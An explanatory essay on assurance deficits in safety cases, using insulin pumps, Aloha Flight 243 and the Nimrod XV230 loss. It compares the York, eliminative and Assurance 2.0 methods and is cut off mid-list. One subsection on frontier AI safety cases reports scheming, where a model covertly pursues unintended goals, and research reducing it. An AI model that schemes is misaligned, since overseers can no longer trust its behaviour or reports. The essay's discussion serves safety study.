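# Assurance deficits: the knowledge gaps in safety arguments, and when doubt should stop an operation

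## What a safety argument is and why some knowledge gap always remains

An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in an argument that a system is safe. The term comes from safety engineering, which tries to prevent accidents in aircraft, railways, medical devices and other systems whose failure can kill. *Managing assurance deficits*, the University of York's guidance for engineers, treats such gaps as permanent because nobody can know everything about a system and its environment. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a system may enter or stay in service without knowing everything that matters about it.

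### The safety case

In many of these industries, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases can be long. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary one for airport surface surveillance that ran to 200 pages.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) shows the parts of a safety argument in a smaller example, a sketched safety case for a hypothetical insulin pump. An insulin pump is a small computerised device that a person with diabetes wears all day. It delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin, as a slow background flow (the basal rate) and as larger single doses (boluses) at meals or to correct high blood sugar. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia),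 which can lead to seizure, coma or death. Too little causes high blood sugar (hyperglycaemia), which is also dangerous.

The argument's top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Five sub-claims support it, one for each hazard on the engineers' list: hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction to the materials. Each sub-claim is that the pump's design and use keep that risk acceptably low. The engineers then divide the sub-claims further. For hypoglycaemia, they consider excess insulin during basal delivery, during a bolus, and during priming, when the user fills the tube before use. For the bolus, they separate infusions the patient commanded from those the patient did not. A branch ends where a document, such as a test report or design analysis, can serve as direct evidence for a claim.

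The argument also needs context, in this case the design documentation, the list of credible hazards, a description of the patients and where they use the pump, and definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Assumptions are conditions the engineers take as true, for example that the hazard list is complete and correct.

Anyone who writes a safety case asserts its claims, but also asserts that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them, that the context fits, and that the evidence supports what it is supposed to support. Hawkins and colleagues hold that engineers can demonstrate such assertions with certainty in very few situations. The missing knowledge is called an assurance deficit.

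Suppose, for example, that nobody has run a control flow analysis on a program. This analysis traces the order in which the program's instructions can execute and would reveal an endless loop. Without it, there is a gap in the evidence for the claim that the program always returns a value. The analysis might support the claim, or it might reveal a loop, which would be counter-evidence, meaning previously undiscovered evidence against the safety claim.

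### Hazards, faults and chance

Sivakumar and colleagues found that researchers also use the terms "doubts", "defeaters" and "uncertainties", but not consistently. Three related ideas are worth distinguishing from assurance deficits.

A hazard is a possible source of harm. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* names over-dosing and under-dosing as the main hazards of automated insulin systems. Over-dosing remains a hazard however well engineers understand it. The assurance deficit is what engineers do not know about when over-dosing happens or how well the safeguards work.

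A known fault differs from an assurance deficit because the engineers already know about it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes one such fault in certain t:slim X2 pumps, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, in which faulty speaker wiring can stop insulin delivery. Ignorance of the wiring problem was an assurance deficit until someone found the problem, after which it was a defect to correct.

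Chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, differs from a gap in knowledge. In *Accuracy of Bolus and Basal Rate Delivery of Different Insulin Pump Systems*, Freckmann, Kamecke and colleagues (2019) weighed 225 one-unit boluses from each of ten pump systems. One system, a patch pump that sticks to the skin, hit the target almost exactly on average, but only 77% of its individual doses came within 15% of the target, compared with at least 99% for each of the other nine systems. Further weighing would describe this scatter more exactly without removing it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. The researchers left some of this too, because they measured only boluses of one and ten units and a basal rate of one unit per hour, and they warned that the results might not apply to other doses. Assurance deficits are epistemic, so if an engineer knows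 precisely how much a pump's doses scatter, the scatter is a risk to manage rather than an assurance deficit.

### Four reasons why a gap remains

A safety claim covers future cases, but the evidence for it comes from past ones. Safety cases rest mostly on inductive arguments, in which true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it as they would in a deductive argument. Freckmann and colleagues tested three pumps of each kind, three times each, but a manufacturer's claim has to cover every pump it will sell, on every day someone wears it. The engineers in the hypothetical safety case also infer the future from the past when they accept the risk that patients will alter their pumps, partly because nobody has reported tampering. A larger sample or a longer record makes this inference more reliable as long as the future resembles the past, which the record itself cannot show.

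No one can show that a list of hazards is complete, either, because that would require surveying possibilities nobody has thought of. Logic can partly help. Every infusion is either commanded or uncommanded, so those two headings cover every case, and Hawkins and colleagues remark that one might defend the division as a tautology. But the headings do not tell an engineer what to look for under them. Some pumps communicate by Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that the definition of a commanded infusion may fail unless it settles whether an attacker's wireless command counts as one.

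Eight years later, in June 2019, Medtronic recalled certain MiniMed pumps that an estimated 4,000 US patients were using (American Hospital Association, 2019). According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, a stranger nearby could connect to such a pump and change its settings. A hazard list that covered only malfunctions and patients' mistakes would omit this danger. A hazard list can also go out of date when the design changes. *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a NASA memorandum (Chen, 2025), gives the example of an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. If all three run the same operating system, one bug can disable them all. Using different software in each removes that danger, but the new components interact with the rest of the aircraft in new ways, so the engineers must search for failures again.

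Tests and models always differ from the world they represent. The sociologist John Downer has emphasized this point most. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) argues that the factors that might matter to a test are potentially infinite, but testers can control only finitely many. They have to use the theories they already hold to help them choose which ones to control.

The main example in Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed, but a flight attendant died. According to Downer, Boeing had designed the metal skin so that a tear of up to 40 inches would open a small flap and let the pressure out safely. Engineers believed that the largest tears would come from a broken engine blade, so they tested the skin by driving blades through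 it. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, and found no major cracks. The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, whereas the aircraft over Hawaii dated from 1969, had imperfect bonding between its metal sheets and had spent years in warm, salty air. Salt water seeped between the sheets, small cracks formed along a line of rivets, and the cracks joined into one too long for the design to contain.

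Downer calls such events epistemic accidents, which occur because a technological assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. He expects more of them in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to draw on. He also expects them to recur until someone finds the false assumption, which engineers can then correct. He argues that epistemic accidents must exist because some accidents result from mistaken beliefs about how a system works, and even the best-founded beliefs about complex systems carry some uncertainty. Strictly, this doesn't follow, since it could be that only careless beliefs ever cause accidents, and a real case is needed to rule that out. Flight 243 is an imperfect example because the official investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance programme, and Downer concedes that any single example is open to dispute. The argument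 establishes that some epistemic accidents will happen, but not how often.

The pump is a milder case of a test that leaves something out. Freckmann and colleagues avoided, as far as they could, pressure variations and the siphon effect, in which a difference in height between the pump and the point where insulin enters the body changes the flow. That was sensible for comparing pumps, but in daily life people raise and lower them. In February 2026, Medtronic MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) warned users that a pump above the infusion site can deliver too much insulin and a pump below it too little, especially at distances beyond 14 inches. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 720G System* (2026) gives the cause as device design. This was not an epistemic accident, because researchers had known of the siphon effect for years and the company had found no complaints that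 it could attribute to the problem. The absence of complaints is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because the pump's history does not record the difference in delivery, so a user with low blood sugar would find nothing there that pointed to the pump's height.

Evidence needs grounds for trust, and those grounds need grounds in turn. Suppose a pump's safety case relies on its design document, and someone asks whether the word processor corrupted the file. The engineers answer that nobody has reported the software doing this, and that tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document. But the testers may have tested the wrong version, departed from the procedure or judged the results by a faulty standard. Hawkins and colleagues address such questions in a separate confidence argument, which can stop once "no reasonable observer would deny" that an item counts in favour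 of the claim. This stopping point is workable, but it depends on agreement.

Freckmann and colleagues found that one Medtronic pump delivered 9.9% too much insulin during its first twelve hours. After the tests, the manufacturer recalled the batch of infusion sets (the tubing and needle) that the researchers had used with the pump, because the sets might deliver too much insulin. The researchers had seen no sign of a malfunction, but they could no longer rule one out as the cause of the excess.

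### What does not follow

A knowledge gap is not evidence of danger. The effect of cabin pressure on insulin pumps was poorly understood when Garden, Fan and colleagues (2024) began the work reported in *Effects of atmospheric pressure change during flight on insulin pump delivery*. They put pumps in a pressure chamber and simulated airline flights. During a 20-minute ascent the pumps delivered 0.60 units too much insulin, because air bubbles formed and expanded in it, and during the descent they delivered 0.51 units too little. The researchers then examined the records of seven pilots who wore pumps on 1,081 flights and found no blood sugar readings in the hypoglycaemic range while the pilots were in the air. All seven were grown men, however, and the researchers think the same small excess may explain earlier reports of hypoglycaemia in children, who need less insulin. The study therefore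 closed much of the gap for users like these pilots but left more of it open for children.

Some gaps also matter more than others. Hawkins and colleagues judge a gap by how likely it is that counter-evidence exists and how much of the safety argument that evidence would undermine. Doubt about the word processor hardly matters, since tests of the pump would probably reveal a corrupted document. A missing hazard matters far more, because the whole argument addresses hazards one by one and the rest of it may not reveal the omission.

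A knowledge gap does not mean that nobody can know a system is safe. Chen suggests that knowing this means having ruled out every relevant way the system could be unsafe, and that what counts as relevant depends on who is speaking. A careful buyer who has studied the crash tests can truthfully say that he knows his car is safe, while an engineer who designed part of its safety system, and who must consider many more ways it could fail, can truthfully say that neither of them knows. This explains how people can claim to know that a system is safe and also admit gaps in their knowledge. Chen leaves it to safety regulation to decide which failures should count, and warns that rules less thorough than the public believes produce false confidence.

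If gaps always remain and some matter more than others, people who run dangerous systems need a way to deal with them. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to record each gap and justify whatever remains. Others want engineers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the safety argument, until none is left that could change its conclusion. A third group wants the doubt expressed as a probability. The three groups disagree about whether testing can show that no fault remains, whether mathematical proof can close the gap, and how much doubt should stop an operation that nobody has yet shown to be harmful.

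## First view: record each gap and justify what remains

Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to list the assurance deficits they can find, reduce the ones that matter and explain in writing why the rest are tolerable. The list is useful even before anyone acts on it, because it shows engineers where to look first for counter-evidence. That search has no natural limit, since almost anything might turn out to be wrong with a system. A reviewer can also see which doubts the engineers considered and disagree with their reasons.

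### Two arguments instead of one

Most safety cases contain a single argument that mixes two kinds of reason. For the pump, some reasons explain why it is unlikely to deliver too much insulin, and others explain why a reader should trust the tests, the documents and the people behind them. Hawkins and colleagues object that when authors may include anything that might bear on safety, they add material "just in case". The argument grows long and rambling, and both authors and reviewers overlook missing steps.

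They therefore divide it into a safety argument and a confidence argument. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must directly concern how a hazard arises or how the design controls it. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Most of these are about the engineers' work, such as whether the testers followed their procedure.

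Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which arrows connect each claim to its sub-claims, context and evidence. Each arrow stands for an assertion that could be false. An asserted inference is the assertion that the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them, for example that a pump is adequately safe if its credible hazards are under control. An asserted context is the assertion that background information, such as the list of hazards, suits the argument that relies on it. An asserted solution is the assertion that a piece of evidence supports its claim, for example that a stress test shows that a component can withstand the forces it will meet in use. Hawkins and colleagues mark each arrow with a black rectangle, which they call an assurance claim point, and attach part of the confidence argument to it.

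Context and evidence must both be trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate, meaning the right thing to rely on at that point in the argument. A perfectly executed stress test is trustworthy, but it is inappropriate if real use involves different kinds of forces. Hawkins and colleagues want a separate argument for each property, because trustworthiness is generally easier to show and engineers might otherwise neglect appropriateness.

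Confidence in every step of an argument does not guarantee confidence in its conclusion, because small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps that each deserve 95% confidence, it deserves only about 60%. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that overall confidence is more than a collection of confidence in the parts. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) nevertheless rejects the split, arguing that justified confidence in every premise and inference automatically implies confidence in the conclusion, so engineers need no special confidence argument.

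*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) raises a more practical objection, that the confidence arguments may become complex. Hawkins and colleagues concede that a large safety case may contain too many assertions to support one by one, and they would begin with those that matter most for reducing risk. They report that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument made arguments clearer and the core safety argument shorter, but they call this experience preliminary. It is not clear that this separation has become normal practice. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners recruited through their own professional networks. The most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist.

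### The pump's design document

For each assertion, engineers must persuade a sceptical reader that there are good grounds to believe it, that they have identified the deficits in it, and that the remaining deficits are too small to cause concern. To justify a remaining deficit, they consider how likely significant counter-evidence is to exist and how much the rest of the safety argument depends on the assertion.

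In the hypothetical safety case, the pump's design document is part of the context for the main claim. If it misdescribes the pump, the engineers have argued for the safety of a pump that differs from the real one. Richard Hawkins, first author of the 2011 paper, returned to this example in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). He sketches the grounds for trusting the document: qualified engineers wrote it, independent reviewers checked it for errors, and the company manages its documents rigorously.

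The 2011 paper deals with the doubts that such grounds leave. Two concern the document's trustworthiness, since the word processor may have corrupted the file or the safety case may refer to the wrong version. Another concerns its appropriateness, since a patient may have altered the pump, and even a perfect document would then describe a different machine. Hawkins and colleagues answer this doubt in the same two steps as the one about the word processor. First, counter-evidence is unlikely, because the patients are generally responsible and there are no reports of tampering. Second, little else in the argument depends on the pump being unaltered, because it checks its own operation and would probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm.

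The alarm is a better answer than the absence of reports because it offers some protection even if patients do tamper with their pumps. The absence of reports may mean only that nobody looked. In Hawkins and colleagues' general pattern, however, engineers need to show only that counter-evidence is unlikely or that little depends on it, not both. This is reasonable for the word processor, but for the list of hazards it would allow engineers to judge a missing hazard unlikely and stop there, even though the whole argument depends on the list.

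The treatment of tampering also shows how much the method leaves to judgement. The imaginary engineers accept a small remaining doubt in the 2011 version, but in Hawkins's later version they reject the doubt altogether because tests before release have shown the pump to be tamper-proof. The later pump may have a better design, but its testers could only have tried the alterations they thought of.

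### Four responses and a stopping rule

Hawkins and colleagues offer four responses to a deficit that is too serious to accept. Suppose a manufacturer has tested a pump only at doses of one and ten units, and does not know how accurately it delivers the much smaller doses some children need.

- Engineers can change the design, for example by adding a sensor that stops the pump when the flow is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a hardware backup where engineers cannot adequately verify the software.
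- They can change the operation, by limiting the pump to patients who need larger doses.
- They can change the safety argument, by adding an independent source of evidence, such as patients' blood sugar records.
- They can strengthen the confidence argument with more evidence, here by testing smaller doses.

Later guidance from the University of York also lists accepting the risk as a strategy. It recommends that engineers consider starting with extra restrictions and relaxing them as they learn more from operation. For example, the manufacturer might sell the pump for adults first and for small children later. This lets engineers restrict a system because of what they do not know, before it has harmed anyone, but it works only if operation would reveal the problem. The Medtronic pumps that delivered too much insulin when users wore them above the infusion site kept no record of the excess,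 so engineers would have learned little about it from years of apparently normal use.

Engineers could collect evidence forever, so they also need a rule for stopping. Hawkins and colleagues require the effort spent on a deficit to reflect its risk. Experts estimate that risk by judging how likely the assertion is to be false and how badly the safety argument would be damaged if it were. Doubts about the word processor might deserve an hour's thought, and doubts about the hazard list months of work. The rule resembles the British regulatory principle that an organisation must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets it stop when the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

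But the experts have to estimate the risk of something they have not examined. They can do this fairly well for familiar gaps, such as untested combinations of settings in a pump much like its predecessors, but they do it badly when the gap comes from a mistaken theory. Boeing's engineers believed that the largest tears in a fuselage would come from broken engine blades. They would probably have rated their ignorance about old, badly bonded skin as a small risk and, following the stopping rule, spent little on it.

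A gap is even harder to judge when another company has the missing knowledge. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) addresses this problem in defence projects by specifying what software suppliers must tell the people who write the safety case for the whole aircraft or vehicle.

### One gap in many branches

Engineers who judge deficits one at a time can miss a weakness that many parts of the argument share. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a real case in which a piece of test equipment was found to have been out of calibration after the safety case had been released. This cast doubt on every test that relied on it. A safety argument has the shape of a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches, and the diagram doesn't connect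 two test reports that depend on the same instrument.

This undermines the usual reason for accepting a gap. Suppose each of ten claims has its own two supporting tests. An engineer can truthfully say that losing any one test would do little harm, because the claim would still have the other. But if the same faulty instrument produced all twenty results, all ten claims lose their support.

Hobbs and colleagues propose recording who produced and approved each piece of evidence, when, and with what equipment. A program can then lower confidence in every item that involves the same person or instrument and recalculate confidence in the main claim. They tried this on a safety case with 42 pieces of evidence, which they had constructed for a train control system. The program flagged a fictional approver, Jane Green, who had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She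 had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting all her approvals reduced confidence in the main claim by 68%.

The percentage is uncertain, because it depends on someone's estimates of confidence and because three hours may be long enough for 29 pages. Hobbs and colleagues admit that an approver could also defeat the check by leaving a report unread for a couple of days. But whatever the exact figure, the safety case depends heavily on one person, and a reader of the tree would not see this. Hawkins and colleagues had already asked engineers to check whether separate lines of argument share a deficit, and Hobbs and colleagues add a way to do so.

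### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The main objection to this view is that a written safety case can hide gaps as well as reveal them. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

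*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in its analysis "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was finished, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called unrealistic. These failures reflected a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

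The fatal hazard was therefore on the list, with a label showing that nobody had properly assessed it. The organisations recorded the gap but failed to justify leaving it. Someone who favours the York approach can reply that they broke its central rule, and Haddon-Cave agrees that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Even on that defence, a record protects people only if someone with the authority and the will to act reads it. The rating of H73 also shows how the stopping rule can fail, because once the team had called the risk tolerable, further work on it looked unnecessary.

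In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a wider culture of "paper safety". Military safety cases were too long, and many gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft often wrote them. Few people at the Nimrod's home base even knew that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave also warned that a GSN diagram that starts from the claim that a system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and noted that some diagrams were yards long. Tim Kelly, a co-author of the 2011 paper, had warned in 2008 that complex, colourful diagrams can make people overconfident.

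Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", have the armed services or their regulator, rather than industry, write them, and give maintainers and operators a major role. In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite his review as evidence of the problems they aim to solve by separating arguments. Separation would have made the Nimrod documents easier to read, but it would not have fixed QinetiQ's failure to read them.

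### Confirmation bias and thin evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to ignore evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage this bias because their authors set out to show that a system is safe. The York method reduces the danger by requiring authors to list reasons for doubt, but some danger remains because the same authors may decide which doubts to list, how serious each one is and when to stop.

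Researchers have little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, acknowledged this in *Safety Cases* (2021). They found that the main study of effectiveness relied on interviews and earlier literature, which contained very little systematic research. They also found reports of large projects that had used safety cases and succeeded, but considered these little more than detailed anecdotes. Some critics think engineers would do better to follow detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry, but nobody has rigorously compared the two approaches.

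Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail, because evidence of their effect is hard to gather. Accidents are rare, companies seldom share their safety cases, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice for an experiment. Most other safety methods lack such evidence too. Habli and colleagues propose studying how safety cases change what engineers understand and do, and testing that explanation against rival ones. One study could compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents required by an aviation software standard, counting safety events caused by software over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software but reduce accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases would help most where engineers have the least experience. Three years later, Sivakumar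 and colleagues still found published reports of difficulty in identifying, assessing and mitigating assurance deficits.

### Hawkins's revised method

Hawkins's 2025 paper responds to three criticisms of safety cases: confirmation bias, writing them only after engineers have finished the system, and treating them as paperwork. He thinks better use of existing notations would help more than new ones. His method has six stages. Engineers draft one level of the safety argument, look for challenges to it, decide how to answer each challenge, and make the necessary changes before drafting the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the organisation monitors and updates it while the system is in use.

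Engineers can answer a challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, or adding a confidence argument. They can also monitor the system for counter-evidence or add an operational argument, which shows that people will use and maintain the system as its designers assumed. In the pump example, one challenge is that the hazard log may be incomplete. A report from earlier pumps confirms that it is, because patients have had allergic reactions to the materials and the log does not mention them. The engineers add the hazard to the log and a matching claim to the safety argument. They also defend the process that produced the log and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

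This is better than waiting for a reviewer to find the omission, because the engineers can still change the design. But a good process for finding hazards does not show that the list is complete, and users can report a new hazard only after encountering it. The developers are also still the first to judge which challenges are significant, and Hawkins tells them to leave out trivial ones. The main protection against their bias is still independent review, which the Nimrod project nominally had.

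Hawkins recommends keeping a record of the challenges that engineers have answered, so that later readers can check the answers. He accepts that an organisation may have to restrict or halt operation while it assesses a new challenge, but he gives no threshold for doing so. The method still needs validation. The pump is a simple illustration, and Hawkins wants independent developers to try the method on larger and more complete cases.

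### Safety cases for AI

Since 2024 researchers have sketched safety cases for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) judge this work by the standards of older industries. They mainly object that AI researchers mostly justify a model after developing it, by arguing that tests before release found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, they say, an engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with testing only one step among many. They want evidence from the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and warn that otherwise AI safety cases could become "paper safety".

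Part of the difference may be unavoidable. Engineers design an engine part by part, but AI developers train a model and then have to find out what it can do, so tests of the finished model inevitably carry more weight. The complaint is stronger where AI researchers have left steps out of the argument. One sketch links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. In the 2011 paper's terms, this is an asserted solution that nobody has defended.

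Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers borrowed safety cases because they had succeeded in other industries, and that this reason no longer holds unless the researchers also borrow those industries' methods. The argument would be more persuasive if that success were better established. Habli, a co-author, had called the evidence for it weak in 2021.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers apply ordinary risk management by keeping a log of hazards, reducing each risk and naming a risk owner, who decides whether to accept what remains. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used a training technique to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remainder as a residual risk.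 But researchers measured that rate in tests, and nobody knows how far it would hold outside them. A risk owner would also have to accept this assurance deficit.

The stopping rule is also hard to apply when the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of this harm appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate a risk assessment. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem, but it is hard to see how. The principle allows a developer to stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. Someone would first have to decide how large a finite loss to assume, or how small a chance to ignore.

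## Second view: look for doubts until none could change the verdict

The York method lets engineers stop working on a gap once they judge its risk to be small. Other researchers are stricter and require engineers to keep searching for defeaters until they are confident that no remaining defeater could change the decision to use the system.

### Counting the doubts

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that scientists support a theory by ruling out the ways it could be false, rather than by collecting examples that agree with it. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied this idea to safety cases, an approach they later named eliminative argumentation. In their scheme, a successful test raises confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

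They distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Eliminative Induction* (2013), by the same three authors, gives the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert who found an ambiguous symbol would rebut the claim. The engineers' evidence is that a design review found no ambiguities and that logs of people using the keypad show no errors. The engineers list six doubts about this evidence.

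| Doubt | What it attacks | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers looked at an old design | Evidence | Yes |
| The review process was poor | Inference | Yes |
| The logs are inaccurate | Evidence | Yes |
| There were too few trials to expose an ambiguity | Inference | Yes |
| The people in the trials were not typical users | Inference | No |
| The conditions in the trials were not typical | Inference | No |

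Goodenough and colleagues score this claim 4 out of 6, which means that the engineers had removed four of the six doubts on their list. A score of 0 would not mean that the claim was false, nor would a score of 6 mean that it was certain.

Such a score is not a probability, so removing 3 doubts out of 5 does not make a claim 60% likely to be true. A score of 3 out of 5 also differs from 6 out of 10, because 6 out of 10 leaves four doubts open instead of two. The 2012 report shows how the score and the probability can differ, using a program made of four blocks of code. The engineers want to know whether any block contains an error so serious that every run through it fails. They run one test, which passes through three of the blocks successfully and raises the score from 0 out of 4 to 3 out of 4. But if only one block in a thousand contains such an error, the test raises the probability that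 the program has none only from 99.6% to 99.9%.

The same test scores 1 out of 2 if the engineers count paths through the program instead of blocks, because it followed one of the two paths. Either way, the same block remains untested. Goodenough and colleagues prefer their score to the probability because it shows what the engineers learned from the test. It does, but someone deciding whether to run the program also needs to know that a gross error was unlikely from the start.

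Finding a new doubt can lower the score. Suppose a reviewer points out that the keypad logs record only errors that somebody noticed. The score falls from 4 out of 6 to 4 out of 7, although the keypad has not changed and the engineers now understand their evidence better. A manager who rewarded high scores would give engineers a reason to stop looking for doubts, or to list trivial ones they could remove at once. Goodenough and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the doubts that remain and pay little attention to the total.

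Graydon (2016) objects to the counting itself in a NASA memorandum, *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it to rank hypotheses of the same kind. Cohen ordered the tests, starting with those most likely to refute a hypothesis, and made each test include all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed four tests had therefore survived everything that a hypothesis with three passes had, and more. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering, so their scores treat all doubts as equal. Graydon compares the doubt that engineers tested the wrong version of the software with the doubt that a random memory error corrupted the test report. Each counts as one, although the first could easily matter and the second almost certainly doesn't. An argument can therefore score higher than another despite having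 weaker support.

Goodenough and colleagues had already replied that developers would not bother to list trivial doubts. Graydon answers that honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the blocks and paths show. He also found no study of whether the scores help anyone. His criticism of the score is convincing, but it does not apply to the search for doubts, which engineers can carry out without counting anything.

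When engineers confirm a doubt, they can fix the system or narrow the claim they make about it. For example, if a device sometimes fails in the cold, they can limit the claim to temperatures above freezing and tell people not to use the device below that. Narrowing the claim repairs the argument at once, but safety then depends on people following the instruction.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) replace the score with a standard that an argument either meets or fails. Their method, Assurance 2.0, aims at indefeasible confidence. Engineers reach it when they have considered all credible doubts and answered them thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. They may still have doubts, as long as they have identified them and are confident they would not affect the outcome.

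The method requires every step of the argument to be deductive, whereas most safety cases rely on inductive steps. Bloomfield and Rushby think that an inductive step contains either a fallacy or a missing sub-claim. For example, controlling every hazard on a list does not prove that an insulin pump is safe. The engineers must add a side-claim that the list contains every hazard and that they have considered the hazards in combination. They might support it by showing that a team diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

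This makes the logic tidier but doesn't close the gap, because a diligent team can still miss a hazard. It helps because the weakest assumption in the argument now has its own sentence, where a reviewer can see and challenge it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what engineers conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed more armour, because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted. The count was correct, but people had wrongly taken it to show that the fuselage needed the armour. To guard against such mistakes, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence would be much more likely if the claim were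 true than if it were false. They also favour varied evidence, because after many successful tests another success is expected and adds little.

Anyone can attach a doubt, even a vague feeling that something is wrong, to any part of the argument. Somebody must then either dismiss it or make it specific enough to be a defeater and investigate. If the defeater is correct, the engineers change the argument, and perhaps the system. If it is mistaken, they keep it in the file with the reasons against it, so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer. Until they resolve the defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported.

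Bloomfield and Rushby designed this rule mainly for the period before a system enters service. If an organisation applied it literally after that, anyone could invalidate a working system's safety case by raising a single doubt that nobody had yet examined. The organisation would have to decide which doubts were serious enough to restrict or halt operation while somebody examined them.

Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they cast doubt on a claim without showing it to be false. An exact defeater asserts the opposite of the claim, for example that the pump is not safe. In eliminative argumentation, engineers begin with an exact defeater and try to refute it, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat the approach as one option within their own method. They cite reports that engineers have used it successfully on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Reviewers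 can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe or that the safety case fails. This helps against confirmation bias because its writers succeed by finding faults.

### Doubts that engineers accept

Engineers cannot resolve every doubt. An earlier report by Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), describes a system that can tolerate two faults during a mission. There may be good evidence that two is enough, but a third fault could always occur. The engineers may accept this residual doubt only if they do so consciously and record the decision.

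To accept it, they must show that the risk is below a threshold for concern, considering both the chance that they have misjudged the doubt and the worst that could then happen. In the 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into four classes:

- A significant doubt is above the threshold by itself. Engineers may not accept it, and must remove it or reduce its effect.
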